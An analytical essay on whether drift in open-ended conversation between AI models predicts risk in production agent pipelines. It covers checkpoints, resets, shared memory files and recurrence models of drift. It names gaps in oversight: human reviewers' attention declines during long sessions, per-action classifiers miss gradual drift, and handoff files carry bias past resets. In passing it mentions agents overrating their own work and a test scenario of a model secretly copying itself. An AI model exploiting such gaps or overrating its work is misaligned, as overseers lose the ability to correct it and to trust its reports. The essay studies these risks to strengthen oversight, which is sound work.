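# Does drift in open-ended conversation between AI models predict risk in production agent pipelines?

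## Self-talk, agent pipelines and what prediction would mean

People first used large language models mostly one question at a time. Companies now also connect them to software, give them jobs that take several steps, and feed the output of one copy to another. Researchers have separately let copies of a model talk to each other without a task, and these conversations have often drifted towards a fixed theme or grown steadily more extreme. It is far from clear what we can infer from them about how models behave in production pipelines.

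On the surface, the settings have little in common. In a typical experiment, someone gives two copies of one model a greeting and lets them answer each other until they reach a set limit. Nothing depends on the conversation. By contrast, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. A language model acting as judge then scores its confidence in each answer, and human experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest.

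### Terms

An **agent** is a language model that uses tools over several steps to pursue a goal. A tool is any software the model can operate by writing a command, such as a search engine or a database. The **harness**, which some authors call a scaffold, is the software, prompts and permissions around the model that turn it into an agent. The harness sends text to the model, reads the reply, runs any command in it and returns the result to the model.

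A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Each running copy is an **instance**. All instances of a model share the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, but each has its own **context**, the text the model can see when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context more technically as the set of tokens (word fragments) included when sampling from the model.

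A **pipeline** is a production system in which agents carry out set stages of a task and pass on the results. Its designers can add checkpoints and resets. At a **checkpoint**, a person or a reviewing program must approve the work before it continues. A **reset** clears an agent's context or restores its computing environment to an earlier state. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes a context reset from compaction. In compaction, the harness summarises the conversation so far and the same agent continues from the summary. After a context reset, a fresh agent starts with an empty context and a handoff file that describes the state of the work. That file is a **shared channel**, meaning any place where one instance can leave text that another will read, such as a chat or a memory store. An agent's influence can therefore persist after a reset clears its context.

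**Self-talk** is conversation between instances of one model with no task and no human. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) uses the broader term "self-play", which also includes debates where the experimenter assigns each instance a side.

**Drift** is gradual movement of a model's behaviour away from its starting instructions or its usual conduct. Researchers measure it against different baselines. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses the turn-by-turn divergence between the model under test and a reference policy, while studies of "persona drift" start from the personality that the provider specified. **Escalation** is drift in which each exchange is more extreme or more harmful than the last, as in a quarrel that gets nastier with every reply. An **attractor state** is a pattern that a given model's conversations settle into from many starting points.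 The term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where a standard example is a marble that ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever one lets go of it. Two instances that end up thanking each other endlessly have reached a harmless attractor state, while an escalating quarrel may never settle into one.

### How a small bias repeats

A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so any change in its behavior from turn to turn comes through the context. When two instances of a model talk, the program linking them adds each instance's reply to the other's context, and the other's next reply continues from that text. If an experimenter opens with a 20-word greeting and each reply is 200 words long, then after 40 replies the transcript contains 8,000 words by the model and 20 by a person.

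In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that a small bias can build up when a model talks to itself. He compares this to asking an image generator to reproduce a picture, then to reproduce its own copy, for hundreds of rounds. Random errors would partly cancel, but a slight bias in one direction adds up until the picture is a caricature. In conversation, a bias too faint to notice in a single answer shifts the text a little, and the next reply starts from the shifted text and shifts it further. Both speakers in self-talk have the same weights and therefore the same bias, so neither is likely to correct the other. Alexander offers this as a theory, and it leaves open how far the text shifts, since a conversation may also contain forces that pull it back.

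Pipelines contain the same loop because, as Ko and Geiping point out, agents generate outputs that become inputs to later model calls. In the insurance system, whatever the agent writes about the patient's coverage can influence its review of medical necessity. But the number of passes is small, and each stage can bring in text that the model did not write, such as a medical record. The relevant quantities are therefore how often the model's own text returns as input and how much other text comes in with it.

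### Where the settings differ

The table compares the two ends of a range, self-talk and a pipeline like the insurance one. Some production agents run for long stretches with broad permissions, although 68% of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey take at most ten steps before a human intervenes.

| | Self-talk | Insurance-type pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | None, or an invitation to chat freely | A set objective, split into fixed stages |
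| Length of run | As many turns as the experimenter allows | Ends when the request is complete |
| What survives a reset | Usually nothing; the next conversation starts fresh | Whatever the harness saves: case files, handoff notes, memory |
| Who else is in the loop | Another instance of the same model | Clinicians, expert reviewers, a model that scores answers |
| Tools | Usually none | Look-ups in records and coverage data |
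| Irreversible acts | None; the product is text | A wrong answer can cost money or delay a patient's treatment |
| Human checks | After the run, if at all | During the work, on doubtful answers and a sample of the rest |

Some rows suggest less risk in production than in self-talk, and others suggest more. A goal, a short run and human checks give drift less room. Tools and irreversible actions make any remaining drift more harmful, because text that would be harmless in a chat may be executed as a command in a harness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) warns that the gap between constrained tests and deployment may lead people to underestimate real-world risk. It would therefore be a mistake to treat self-talk as the worst case.

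Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make a related argument in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* about tests that describe a situation to a bare model and ask what it would do. They argue that the answers need not match the behavior of an agent built on the same model, because the inputs, possible outputs, interaction with an environment and internal processing all differ, though they regard the matter as an open empirical question. Their example is a model that learns it will be replaced. The questionnaire states this fact, mentions the chance to make a secret copy, and asks for a yes or no. A working agent would find the news in an email, between lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and would not be given a list of options. Self-talk avoids part of this criticism because the experimenter observes what the model does instead of relying on its prediction.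 But the model only talks, without tools or unrelated information from the outside world.

### Four meanings of "predicts"

**Predictive validity** is how well a result in one setting forecasts behaviour in another. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the idea to whether AI evaluation scores predict performance in real deployment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. People who say that self-talk does or does not "predict" trouble in production may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

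Prediction could mean that a model that drifts in conversation also drifts at work. To test this, a researcher needs a description of the behaviour that fits both settings. An agent that fills in insurance forms is unlikely to praise the oneness of all things, so finding no such language in its logs would prove little. A better candidate would be a tendency such as growing agreement with whatever the previous text asserts. The researcher would then look for that tendency in many production runs of the same model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements: statistical sufficiency (a sample large enough to tell a signal from noise), test inputs that represent deployment, and robustness beyond the particular items in the test. Ruling out, with 95% confidence, a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand independent runs takes about 3,000 runs without a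 case.

Prediction could mean that models rank in the same order in both settings, so the model that drifts most in self-talk also causes the most trouble in pipelines, even if the trouble looks quite different. This would help a buyer choose between models. To test it, researchers would need to measure a set of models in both settings, inside the same harness, because otherwise the ranking may reflect differences between harnesses. They would also need more than two models, since two would fall in the same order by chance half the time, while the chance of a complete match for five is 1 in 120.

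*Rates convert.* So many escalations per hundred conversations correspond to so many failures per hundred thousand pipeline runs. A risk manager would like this best, and it asks for the most. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, discuss the same problem in economics, with a framework they take from Armin Falk and James Heckman. Write the outcome as

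Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

and let the experiment vary X₁ while it holds the other causes fixed. For the size of the effect to carry over, f must be separable in X₁, so that the effect of X₁ does not depend on the other causes, and Y must be linear in X₁. For the direction alone to carry over, Y need only move consistently one way as X₁ grows, and the other causes must not reverse the relationship. Now let Y be the amount of drift, X₁ the number of turns, and the remaining causes the goal, the tools and the checks. Separability would mean that one more turn adds the same drift with a checkpoint as without one. Since people install checkpoints precisely to alter that, a constant conversion factor looks implausible from the start. The direction could well survive, though an effect that shrinks to almost nothing has kept its direction too, and is no use as a warning.

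Developers forecast rates of misbehaviour by other means. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method in which researchers take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They count the misbehaviour in these replies, then repeat the count on live traffic after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists three tests for such a forecast: whether it missed any important kind of misbehaviour, whether it got the direction of change right, and whether the estimated rates came close to the observed ones. OpenAI calls the last of these the "highest possible quality standard". The method depends on representative conversations and realistic tool responses, and self-talk supplies neither.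 OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. Because it regenerates only one reply, it could also miss drift that the new model would build up over many turns of its own.

When nobody knows how to convert a simulated estimate into a production one, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends safety factors like those engineers use for bridges, adjusting the estimate by a margin that grows with doubt about the simulation. This is sensible, but the margin is a judgement and does not turn the simulation into a forecast. Any such factor also becomes outdated. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, which go stale as models improve.

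*A mechanism exists.* The experiment establishes only that feeding a model its own output can produce drift. A controlled comparison is enough to show this, without production data. Researchers run the loop, then run the same model with the loop cut or with outside text added, and see whether the drift goes away. Engineers then know what to look for, but not how often it will occur. For the gravest behaviours, little further evidence may be available because, as Uuk and colleagues observe, researchers may have no responsible way to test them under realistic conditions.

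### The case for carry-over and the case against

The best argument that drift would carry over to pipelines is that the weights are the same. A harness changes the text around a model but not the model itself, and most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use off-the-shelf models without further training. Any tendency seen in self-talk is therefore present at every stage of a pipeline that runs on that model, and may also be present in the reviewer if that is another instance. Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when it is plainly mediocre, so such a reviewer may be a weak check. Shared channels can also turn many short runs into one long one, because each instance picks up the text that the last one left.

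One objection is that self-talk leaves out what production adds. Alexander himself writes in Astral Codex Ten that if you ask Claude about flatworm genetics, it answers about flatworm genetics, with no detectable shift. The bias accumulates only without grounding. A task supplies grounding at every step, through records, test results and a question that somebody wants answered, and then the run ends. On this view, an experiment that removes the task, the tools and the reader creates the one environment in which a negligible bias can grow, so its results are little guide to any other environment.

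I find the objection strong for a pipeline whose runs are truly separate, but weaker once something persists between them. Pan and colleagues note that AI agents in insurance get their feedback late, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. An expert who looks at one doubtful answer at a time may well catch a mistake, yet could miss a slow loosening of what counts as medically necessary across thousands of cases. The feedback loop could cause that loosening only if later runs read what earlier runs wrote, for instance in a memory store of past decisions. Otherwise each request starts from the same place, and the bias can't accumulate.

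## How production agents are run: surveys and usage records

Whether later runs read what earlier runs wrote depends on how companies set up their agents. In the fullest survey of these setups, conducted between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agent systems and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main results are based on the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot.

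### What builders reported in 2025

Most of these agents had little autonomy. Sixty-eight percent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows, in which developers fix the order of the tasks and the agent decides only how to carry out each one. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it confined the agent to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with rigorous automated tests.

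Of 67 systems, 92.5% served people rather than other software. Of the 31 builders who answered the evaluation question, 74% relied on people to check the output and 52% used a model as judge, mostly alongside people. Several interviewed teams limited the damage a bad output could do. For example, one agent that investigates software outages can write bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system.

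The percentages are rough. The 68% figure, based on 60 answers, has a sampling margin of about 12 points either way, and the 74% figure, based on 31 answers, has a margin of about 15. Bias is probably the bigger problem. The researchers recruited through Berkeley events, an industry meetup and their own professional networks, and the interviewed teams are mostly in the Americas. They were also studying successful deployments, so a system that its owners had shut down after it misbehaved was unlikely to appear. Six of the 20 case studies were still pilots. The builders described their own systems, and nobody inspected the logs. Pan and colleagues offer the results as qualitative evidence "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates".

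The ten-step figure counts the steps between human interventions, but drift depends on what stays in the context. If an engineer approves the tenth step and tells the agent to continue, everything the agent wrote in those ten steps stays in its context. The survey is therefore good evidence that people checked on agents often, but weak evidence that contexts were short. None of its 13 listed findings concerns memory between runs.

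Whether such limits outlast 2025 depends on why builders imposed them. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argue that builders limited agents' autonomy because agents could not yet be trusted with more. They gave leading models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated retailer of computer parts, and in December 2025 even the best model failed about 40% of them. If they are right, agents would get more autonomy as models improve. Pan and colleagues suspect that frequent human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle. Usage records from 2026 give some evidence on which explanation is right.

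### How long agents run in 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used complete session records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to measure how long each turn lasted. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

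That growth was smooth across model releases, but if better models had been the only cause, it should have jumped with each launch. Anthropic infers that models could already handle more independence than users gave them. This is evidence that capability alone doesn't explain the ten-step limit, since some of the caution of 2025 was apparently habit, which can change without a new model.

Short turns can also produce a long context, because a single session can contain many of them and each starts from the text left by the earlier ones. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic.

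Records for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, show the same gap between ordinary and extreme use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, counting overlapping turns separately, which is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. By mid-August, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Before June the ratio had been below one.

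OpenAI's own usage is a poor guide to the average company's, because its staff have no usage limits and know the models well. Johnston and colleagues found that outside OpenAI the median user runs Codex only occasionally, and just 17.3% of people with organisational accounts had used it in the previous 28 days. Those few use it heavily. According to OpenAI, Codex produced 64% of the output that enterprise customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined as of June.

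Capability tests yield far longer figures, which people often mistake for run lengths. According to Anthropic's study of autonomy, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the "time horizon" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers first estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task, then fit a curve that relates task length to a model's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which that chance is one half. METR notes that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent five times as fast would finish a five-hour task in one hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are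 also getting harder to measure.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the jobs that the company's own researchers give them, which are messier than METR's tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents finished an estimated 46% of jobs without human help when the work would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For jobs of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

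The commentator Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as Google's. He is right that a benchmark horizon should not be treated as a measure of unaided office work. But part of the gap is expected, because benchmark tasks are fully specified and have a clear test of success, while a colleague's request may leave out much of what the agent needs to know.

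These success rates don't quite measure what matters for drift, because an agent that fails may run for as long as one that succeeds, or longer if it keeps trying. Hours are also only a rough guide. A coding agent that runs a test every few minutes keeps receiving text it did not write, so an hour of its work may contain fewer uninterrupted passes through its own text than ten minutes of self-talk.

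### Designs with more than one agent

Anthropic notes that a year earlier many of the most sophisticated agents ran as a single conversation thread, while some systems now consist of several agents that work for hours without human involvement. These multi-agent systems are arranged in several quite different ways, which pass text between instances differently.

The most widely documented arrangement runs agents side by side. A Codex user can open several threads, each with a largely separate workspace, and move between them to check progress or correct course. Johnston and colleagues found that in the week before June 11, 2026, 67.4% of organisational users never had two threads working at once, and most of those who did peaked at two. Inside OpenAI, 10.7% never had more than one, and 28.6% had five or more agents running at some point in the week. Unless two threads edit the same files,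 the user is the only link between them, so running them in parallel adds runs without giving drift a new way to spread.

An agent can also launch others, called subagents, to do parts of its job. OpenAI includes subagents when it measures how many agents each researcher has running. In the simplest version, the parent writes instructions once, and the subagent works in its own context and returns only the result. If the parent reads the results, writes new instructions and launches more subagents, the process becomes a loop. The loop is more closed when more of what returns is another instance's opinion rather than evidence.

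Agents that work overnight are usually designed to run in a loop. Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, runs research agents through the night that repeatedly adjust their work to raise an evaluation score, then hand finished code changes to engineers in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Adobe's agents build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Both companies' agents have something measured or checked in each round, which open-ended conversation between models lacks. A score like Nuro's would restrain drift that lowers it, but not drift that leaves it unchanged or raises it in a way the engineers did not intend.

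Persistent text is the arrangement closest to the worry about insurance decisions that ended the previous section. Codex users can save a procedure as a "skill", a folder of instructions that agents load when a task needs it and that colleagues can share. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of active users who invoked at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11, 2026, and reached 96.2% inside OpenAI. A skill that a person wrote and nobody changes passes text only from its author to each run, and might even keep behaviour steady. If agents draft or revise the skill, each instance passes its own habits to the next. The same is true of memory stores and the handoff files that Anthropic's engineers use after a context reset.

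| Design | What an instance reads from other instances | Path of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel threads under one person | Nothing, unless threads share files | Separate runs |
| Fixed sequence of stages | The previous stage's output | One way |
| Parent agent with subagents | Instructions going down, results coming back | A loop if the parent keeps relaunching |
| Overnight optimisation, build-and-verify | The last round's work and its score | A loop with an outside check in each round |
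| Skill that a person wrote | Nothing | One way, from the author to every run |
| Memory or handoff file that agents write | Whatever earlier instances saved | A shared channel that survives resets |

Fixed sequences of subtasks dominated the 2025 interviews, and some had more than 20. If each stage reads mostly what the previous stage wrote, a small bias has up to 20 chances to grow before a chain of that length ends. A memory file has no last stage, so a bias in it could keep growing.

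### What people approve, and what they can see

Human checkpoints have changed faster than anything else in these records. When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

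Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise agents. Beginners approve steps one by one, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder jobs that need more correction. The change in supervision matters for drift because gradual change is hard to notice, so a person who waits for something to look wrong may miss it.

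The agent also provides a checkpoint when it stops to ask for clarification. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. This helps when the model treats a decision as uncertain. But if its standards slip a little with each step, it may not treat the decision as uncertain, because each step looks normal compared with the one before.

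Where people still approve single actions, the approval is mostly routine. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its proposed plans. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

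The testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also gathering evidence for replacing manual approval in its own product. Low stakes are less likely to explain why the testers' attention declined within a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start. This decline makes approval prompts less reliable for catching drift, since longer sessions also give drift more time to build. Many users already skip the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

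Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have run in "auto mode" by default. An automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, far more than the testers did. Automated reviewers still miss some harmful actions, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

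The prompt and the classifier both cover one action at a time, with some information about its surroundings. This suits cases such as an agent about to delete a database, but neither check is likely to catch an agent whose standard for adequate testing has loosened over 300 harmless commands. Someone who reviews the finished work has a better chance of noticing, at least if the change shows in the product. Reviewers are also more likely to notice it in a plan than in a command, since a plan states what the agent means to do, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people do read plans.

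Outside Claude Code, the evidence comes from individual tool calls. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 of them from customers who build their own software on its models through the public API. Some form of human involvement appeared in 73%, which the company considers an upper bound because Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. The share fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample.

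Those figures are reassuring about individual actions. But Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API calls into one session, so it cannot follow a customer's agent from first step to last. The customer could, if it keeps logs and someone reads them in order. Anthropic also cannot see whether the customer's staff review the output later.

### Which laboratory conditions production shares

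Agents without a task are very rare in these records. Codex users ask for working software, documents and analyses, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API. Contexts that contain only the model's own words also appear to be rare, because agents read files, records and test results as they work. The protection this outside material gives against drift may be weakening in software, where agents write a growing share of the code that later instances read, although test results still come from outside the model.

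It is becoming common, at least among heavy users, to let agents run for long stretches without a human reading their output, to approve their actions automatically, and to run several instances at once. The 2025 survey so far predates these habits that it no longer describes coding agents well, though it may still describe agents in insurance offices and banks fairly well. The frontier laboratories are the clearest exception to the survey's findings, and they also run some of the most capable models with the widest access to research systems. A risk that is uncommon across all deployments could therefore be concentrated where a failure would do the most harm.

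None of these studies reports what fraction of an agent's context the model itself wrote, how many deployments let one instance read text that another saved, or how an agent's conduct in its first hour compares with its conduct in its tenth. These measurements would settle the comparison with self-talk. The records are least complete for unattended pipelines, which matter most here. Johnston and colleagues exclude automated batch jobs from their running times, Anthropic's session data cover only interactive use, and the 2025 survey relies on what builders chose to report. Pan and colleagues are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which could supply the missing measurements if the auditors get complete logs, including the memory files.

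## Theory: how drift grows, and what resets and checks do to it

Simple algebra shows why, and how strongly, the outcome depends on how much of an agent's own text returns to its context and how much survives from one run to the next.

### Growth within one run

Alexander's explanation of self-talk, that a small bias builds up as a model answers its own text, is a good starting point. In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, he guesses that the bias arises because a language model simulates a character, so training it towards one trait brings in others that usually go with it. Presumably Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and this produced a character that Alexander calls "kind of a hippie", with a faint interest in consciousness and bliss that, on this account, nobody chose.

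Let d(t) be the amount of drift after t exchanges, on a scale where 0 is the model's usual conduct and 1 is as far as the text can go. Then

d(t+1) = g·d(t) + b

Here b is the constant bias that the model adds at each exchange, and g is the gain, the factor by which a reply multiplies the drift already in the context. A run that starts with zero drift reaches b·(gᵗ − 1)/(g − 1) after t exchanges. If g is below 1, each exchange shrinks the old drift and adds b, so drift levels off at b/(1 − g). If g is 1, drift grows by b at each exchange. If g is above 1, drift grows faster and faster until it hits the ceiling, where the formula stops applying.

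The table uses a bias of 0.01, one hundredth of the way to the ceiling. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured g or b on this scale.

| Gain g | Drift after 10 exchanges | Drift after 50 exchanges | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | Settles at 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.39 | Settles at 1, the ceiling |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Reaches the ceiling after 100 exchanges |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | At the ceiling since exchange 26 | Stays at the ceiling |

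After ten exchanges the four loops look much alike, so a short test could hardly distinguish them. The table also shows that Alexander's argument doesn't require a gain above 1. Tiny biases also reach the ceiling when they merely add up, and they reach it more slowly when the gain is 0.99.

His condition that this happens "absent any grounding" is mostly a claim about g. When text from outside enters the context, the drifted text makes up less of what the model responds to. If the gain falls in proportion to the outside share of the context, which is a simple guess, a gain of 1.1 would drop below 1 once that share passed about 9%. Most pipelines that read records or test results at each stage probably exceed that share. But the outside text also has to be relevant to the behaviour that drifts. For example, thousands of lines of coverage data may do nothing to steady an agent's idea of what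 counts as medically necessary.

### Is the gain above 1?

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) fitted the same recurrence to chains of models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They passed human-written texts along chains of 50 steps, and at each step a model rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it. They scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and fitted a straight line, final score = I + s × initial score, so s is the gain over all 50 steps. Treating the end of one chain as the start of the next puts the attractor at I/(1 − s). Every combination of model, task and property converged.

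They call 1 − s the strength of the attractor, which can mislead. A strong attractor in this sense has a small gain, so the influence of the starting text fades quickly. Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than constrained ones. Two loops can both settle at 1 but approach it at very different speeds. With b = 0.5 and g = 0.5, drift covers half the distance in one exchange, whereas with b = 0.01 and g = 0.99 it needs 69. A constrained task in a pipeline may therefore drift to the same place so slowly that the job ends before it gets there. However, the models in this study are long out of date, and text length is very different from an agent's conduct.

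A more recent study, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to self-talk. It takes its question from Alan Turing, who in 1950 compared putting an idea into a machine with firing a neutron into a nuclear pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, while in a "supercritical" one it sets off a growing chain reaction. In the recurrence, a gain of 1 separates these two cases. The study let three instances of a model talk with no topic, roles or reward, and tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, in runs of 200 to 1,000 rounds. For each block of ten rounds, it measured the cosine distance in meaning from the first block, where 0 means no movement. The distance rose early and then levelled off, averaging 0.19 over the last 500 rounds. It also levelled off when a single model looped on its own output.

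None of 13 interventions, including mixing models from different companies and injecting random noise every 30 rounds, reliably restored a wider range of meaning. Kong and colleagues conclude that these systems resemble subcritical ones. They compare the conversation to an object in a well, where the pull back towards the bottom grows in proportion to the displacement. The recurrence behaves the same way when g is below 1.

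It seems well established that the conversations level off, but a plateau doesn't show that the gain was below 1 to begin with. A loop with a gain of 1.1 also goes flat once it hits its ceiling, and there it would absorb a burst of noise just as easily. To tell the two apart, someone would have to disturb a conversation in its first few exchanges and see whether the disturbance grew. Kong and colleagues use the first ten rounds as their baseline, so their distance measure leaves out any drift within those rounds. The measure also mainly tracks topic, so it might barely change if a quarrel got nastier without changing the subject.

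Kong and colleagues treat the physics as an analogy and say that a formal theory has yet to be developed. They tried to forecast each model's plateau from its first 50 rounds, but their forecasts were off by 0.06 on average, nearly a third of the plateau's value.

For conversations that have a goal, the main formal study is *Drift No More?*. Its researchers gave the model under test and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation. At each turn they measured the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next words, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie. They describe this divergence D with the recurrence

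D(t+1) = D(t) + G(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

where G is the systematic tendency to move, η is random noise of limited size and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If G pulls back when D is large, D settles around a finite level. The researchers derive a bound on the distance from that level, but the derivation assumes that each turn shrinks the distance by a factor between 0 and 1. This amounts to assuming a gain below 1, so the evidence has to come from their experiments.

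In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns while keeping to exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. New instructions pushed against these constraints, for instance by asking for a personal anecdote. The other experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs in retail and air travel. The models under test played customers with fixed goals, and the researchers inserted a reminder of the goal at turns 4 and 7. Divergence did not grow without limit in either experiment. In τ-bench, the reminders lowered it by 6% to 12%, depending on the model, and a judge model's rating of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

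The researchers also fitted a line that predicts the change in divergence from its current level. The gain, which is one plus the line's slope, is 0.04 for GPT-4.1, −0.05 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and −0.43 for LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders. A gain near 0 means that divergence at one turn barely predicts divergence at the next, as would happen if every turn were an independent draw around a fixed average. This is good evidence that divergence doesn't build up within eight turns, but weak evidence for the "restoring forces" the researchers infer.

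Reminders also changed the fitted level less consistently than *Drift No More?* suggests. The level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller LLaMA model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. For the smaller model, the fit with reminders implies a gain of −1.44. With that gain, divergence would swing more and more widely instead of settling, so a straight line describes that case badly.

Eight turns is also short. A loop with a gain of 1.1 and a bias of 0.01 would have drifted only 0.11 by then, which noise could easily hide. The study is therefore reassuring about short conversations with a clear goal, which is how most production agents worked in 2025, but much less so about a coding agent that runs overnight.

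The gain also depends on the instructions in the prompt. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, fed one model's output back to it under two instructions. The text converged on a stable meaning when the model repeatedly paraphrased it, but wandered without settling when the model repeatedly negated it. A gain measured in self-talk is therefore specific to the model and prompt, and there is no reason to expect the same value in a pipeline.

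### What a reset has to remove

Suppose a harness clears the context every k exchanges. If a stretch of work starts with drift D, then k exchanges turn it into gᵏ·D + B, where B = b·(gᵏ − 1)/(g − 1) is the drift that the bias adds along the way. The reset removes most of this, but a share m survives in notes or another shared channel. The next stretch therefore starts at

D′ = m·(gᵏ·D + B) = (m·gᵏ)·D + m·B

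This is the original recurrence with m·gᵏ in place of the gain. Over many resets, drift stays bounded only if m·gᵏ is below 1, so m must be below 1/gᵏ.

With g = 1.1 and k = 10, gᵏ is about 2.59 and the limit on m is about 0.39, so drift would stay bounded even if the notes carried over more than a third of it. With k = 50, gᵏ is about 117 and the limit falls to about 0.0085, which is 45 times as strict. These numbers too are illustrative. With a bias of 0.01, a run of 50 exchanges would hit the ceiling before any reset, so the k = 50 limit matters only for a smaller bias. With a bias of 0.0001, drift would reach 0.12 by the end of one run.

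Bounded drift can still be high. Drift at the end of each stretch approaches B/(1 − m·gᵏ). With a bias of 0.01 and a reset every ten exchanges, this value is 0.16 if no drift survives a reset, 0.22 if a tenth survives, and 0.72 if three tenths survive, a share still small enough to keep drift bounded.

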